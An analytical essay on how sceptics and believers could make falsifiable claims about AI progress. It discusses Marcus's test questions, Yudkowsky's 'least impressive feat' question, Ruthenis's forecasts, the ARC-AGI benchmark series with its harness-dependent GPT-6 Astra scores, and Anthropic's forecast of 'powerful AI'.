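Scott Alexander tested a five-year-old on Marcus's questions. The child scored 73% and GPT-3 scored 63%. If such mistakes proved that GPT-3 has no model of the world, they would prove the same about the child.

The comparison doesn't establish much more than that. On a list of ten questions, for example, a gap of ten percentage points is a single answer. Marcus also chose questions that trip up language models, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. But similar scores can have different causes. A five-year-old may get a question wrong because she has never come across the objects in it, and she will probably get it right a year or two later. GPT-3 had already read far more than she will hear in her lifetime.

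Alexander wanted to put the same questions to people while they were dreaming, and predicted that they would do badly. He said that most adults make similar mistakes when they aren't concentrating. If so, a standard such as "never makes a silly mistake" would exclude people too. A sceptic can reasonably require a system to avoid such mistakes when it is trying hard, as long as the people it is compared with are also trying hard.

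We can ask the same question about the student's discovery. A penfriend serving a life sentence can't come to visit, but most of us would still call that person a friend. Perhaps friends only have to be people who would want to meet if they could. Checking a new standard against unusual people as well as typical ones often shows that it needs more work.

### What would end the view?

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) describes asking a panel of prominent AI researchers for the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody would achieve within two years. They had been happy to say that general intelligence was decades away, but they fell silent at this question. One panellist eventually said that programs, which then got 50% to 60% of Winograd schemas right, would not reach 80% or 90%. This forecast seems to have held, but only just,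 since the best score passed 90% in November 2019.

The question is much harder to evade when it asks for the least impressive feat that AI won't achieve. To answer, a sceptic has to decide where the supposed limit begins, and other people can expect to find out soon whether it is there. A prediction that AI won't win a Nobel Prize next year is safe for anyone to make. One reader of the essay suggested putting the question to machine learning researchers in regular surveys.

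In 2025, Ruthenis conceded more than most sceptics did. He wrote that if language models led to mathematics "being solved", this might invalidate the rest of his predictions. But he did not define "being solved", so two people could look at the same results today and disagree about whether it has happened. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the hardest FrontierMath problems doesn't settle the matter, because Ruthenis had mostly expected AI to beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025.

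In the comments under *A Bear Case*, readers asked Ruthenis what else would change his mind. His list included a model playing a game like *Pokémon* competently without any training on it, AI agents building a huge and original piece of software without human help, and competent people starting to take direction from language models. One reader objected that, by this list, he would change his mind only once language models were already generally intelligent. Ruthenis called this a valid complaint. He had mainly wanted to show that his view could be false, and he expected that if anything did change his mind, it would be a subtle observation he couldn't yet describe.

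Another reader defended him, arguing that people have often named a lesser task as a sign of general intelligence and been wrong, as Hofstadter was about chess. A careful sceptic will therefore name only tasks very close to general intelligence itself, so a more cautious list gives less warning. Both readers' logic seems right to me, which is awkward for anyone hoping for an early test.

Ruthenis also made some forecasts with deadlines. One was that at the end of 2025 language models would still fail a whole class of trick questions, such as how many times the letter "r" occurs in "strawberry". He was 80% sure of his general view and 95% sure of this forecast if that view was right, which gave a combined probability of 76%. But he would count a model's success against the forecast only if it came from larger models and from skills carried over from training on mathematics and code. Companies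 keep most details of their training secret, so outsiders could not have checked this condition.

### The ARC-AGI series

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are the best case for trying out all five questions, because their designer began with a definition. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill at a particular task is a poor measure of intelligence, since developers can "buy" as much skill as they like with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Very roughly, and leaving out several terms:

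intelligence = average over many tasks of [difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)]

Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and learn to play a card game equally well, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million. By this definition, the first is far more intelligent.

Each puzzle in the original benchmark shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for instance by mirroring it or changing one colour to another. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. The puzzles require only very basic knowledge, such as that objects exist and how to count. The organisers keep some of the puzzles secret.

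| Version | Released | What the solver has to do | Early AI score | Later AI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Infer a rule from a few examples | 21% (contest, 2020) | 87.5% (OpenAI's o3, late 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Early 2025 | Interpret symbols and combine rules | 24% (best contest entry, 2025) | Near human level after about a year |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Explore, work out goals and plan | Under 1% (spring 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

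The contests limited how much computing power an entry could use, but o3 faced no such limit, so the two scores for the first version are not directly comparable.

Chollet proposed his test five years before o3 did well on it, and he said what it was meant to measure. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that intelligence is only efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. People also do well on the puzzles, though it's not clear exactly how well. *Summits and Goalposts* says that people score close to 100% on the first version, but also that o3 beat the human baseline with about 80%. Both can be true if a group of people can solve nearly every puzzle between them but the average member can't.

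When o3 succeeded, Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough". As Pfister and Jud report, he also wrote that the benchmark was "not an acid test for AGI". His 2019 paper had already listed the test's weaknesses, including that nobody had established its validity. That counts against reading his remark as an excuse, even though he made it when o3 succeeded.

Pfister and Jud were less impressed by o3. They work at Lab42, which had hosted two of the earlier contests. They point out that a solver can check any proposed rule against the example grids before answering, and that every rule combines a small number of basic operations. A program could therefore succeed by trying huge numbers of combinations. Most problems in life don't allow this, because we can't test a solution in advance. They believe o3 worked this way, at a cost of about $346,000, and they outline a new benchmark with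 much more varied tasks.

Their objection to the benchmark is good, and they propose something testable in its place. Their account of o3 is more doubtful, since OpenAI had not published how the model worked. Later results also make it less likely that a high score requires trying so many solutions. o3's test cost $346,000 for 100 puzzles, or about $3,460 each. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* reports that the Google model scored 98% at $0.52 a puzzle.

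The lower price doesn't prove that Gemini learns more efficiently in Chollet's sense. Developers may have trained it on many similar puzzles, and under his definition, needing more experience to reach the same skill means lower efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of these benchmarks, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency, so a score alone leaves out much of what Chollet wanted to measure. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a system that solves a puzzle can also use the rule in closely related tasks, as someone who had really learned it could.

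### Does each new version move the goalposts?

*Summits and Goalposts* defends ARC-AGI's designers against the obvious complaint that they bring out a harder version whenever machines catch up. It argues that they are running something like a progressive programme. Each version names particular abilities and gives AI developers a fair chance to show them, much as Newton's followers said where to look for Neptune. In a degenerating programme, critics would keep adding reasons why the latest success didn't count.

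This is a strong defence of the benchmarks as measuring instruments. A doctor isn't cheating by using a longer ruler when a child outgrows the old one. The definition has also stayed the same since 2019, and the designers have not denied that the scores improved.

The comparison with Neptune is weaker because Galle might have found no planet, whereas people who design a test for machines can look at what current machines get wrong and include more of it. Aguilera Briones notes that the benchmark's second version was made harder for systems that had beaten the first, and sees a risk that it measures skill at one class of puzzle. A low score on a new version then partly reflects how the designers chose the tasks. It would be better evidence of a missing ability if they had fixed the tasks before seeing how any current model performed.

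Lakatos also required that some new predictions come true. Suppose a sceptic had used each version of the benchmark to argue that AI lacked an ability that no refinement of existing methods could supply. This sceptic would have a poor record, because AI took about five years to do well on the first version, about one year on the second and six months on the third. But using the benchmarks doesn't require that argument. Efficiency comes in degrees, and Pfister and Jud say the same of intelligence. To infer a difference in kind from a low score, a sceptic needs a further assumption.

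The series would end when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI, and Chollet wrote in late 2024 that we will then know general intelligence has arrived. This condition is sensible, but it has no deadline, and someone can always say that a better designer would have found such a task. It would be firmer if he said how long a serious search must fail before the condition counts as met.

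### Two scores on the same day

In May 2026, when *Summits and Goalposts* defended the series, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. On 3 September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The difference comes from the harness, not from progress over time. A harness is the software that shows a model what is happening in the test, passes on its actions and manages the record of what it has done so far. The foundation obtained 62.7% with its Standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, and it uses this score for comparisons. It obtained 99.9% with a harness that let Astra use OpenAI's features for managing the information in a model's input. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", while the foundation said it was not claiming that Astra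 is generally intelligent.

Which score matters depends on the claim. If a sceptic had said that no language model could explore an unfamiliar environment and work out its goal, 62.7% would refute this, assuming that the test measures what it should. The higher score, 99.9%, is better evidence of what a complete product can do. A sceptic might reply that OpenAI's engineers supplied an ability that the model lacked. That reply would be convincing if they had written the features for puzzles like these, but much less so if the same features help with any long task. In either case, both sides should choose the harness before they see the results, or each will quote the score that suits it.

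### A forecast of "powerful AI"

Early in 2025 Anthropic forecast the arrival of "powerful AI", which it described as matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In a comment under *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis points out that the forecast had two versions. Anthropic wrote on its blog that such systems "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", but in its submission to the US government it wrote only that they "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027".

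The blog post gave a date and a rough standard in advance, so its forecast can fail. The "could" in the government version is compatible with almost any outcome. If such systems haven't appeared by the spring of 2027, quoting only the cautious version would be an excuse. Moving the date would be fair if Anthropic gave a reason that led to another prediction. For instance, if it blamed a shortage of chips for the delay, it could predict that progress would speed up once the shortage ended.

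Believers also need to apply the human standard consistently. We wouldn't say that a scientist matched a Nobel Prize winner if colleagues had to choose all her problems and catch her worst mistakes, so a model that needs this much help shouldn't qualify either. The forecast is clearer than many sceptical ones, though, about what would prove it wrong. Ruthenis quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that powerful AI would arrive "almost certainly no later than 2030". If it hasn't arrived by 2031, Amodei will have been clearly wrong about the speed of progress, whether or not machines face any limit in principle.
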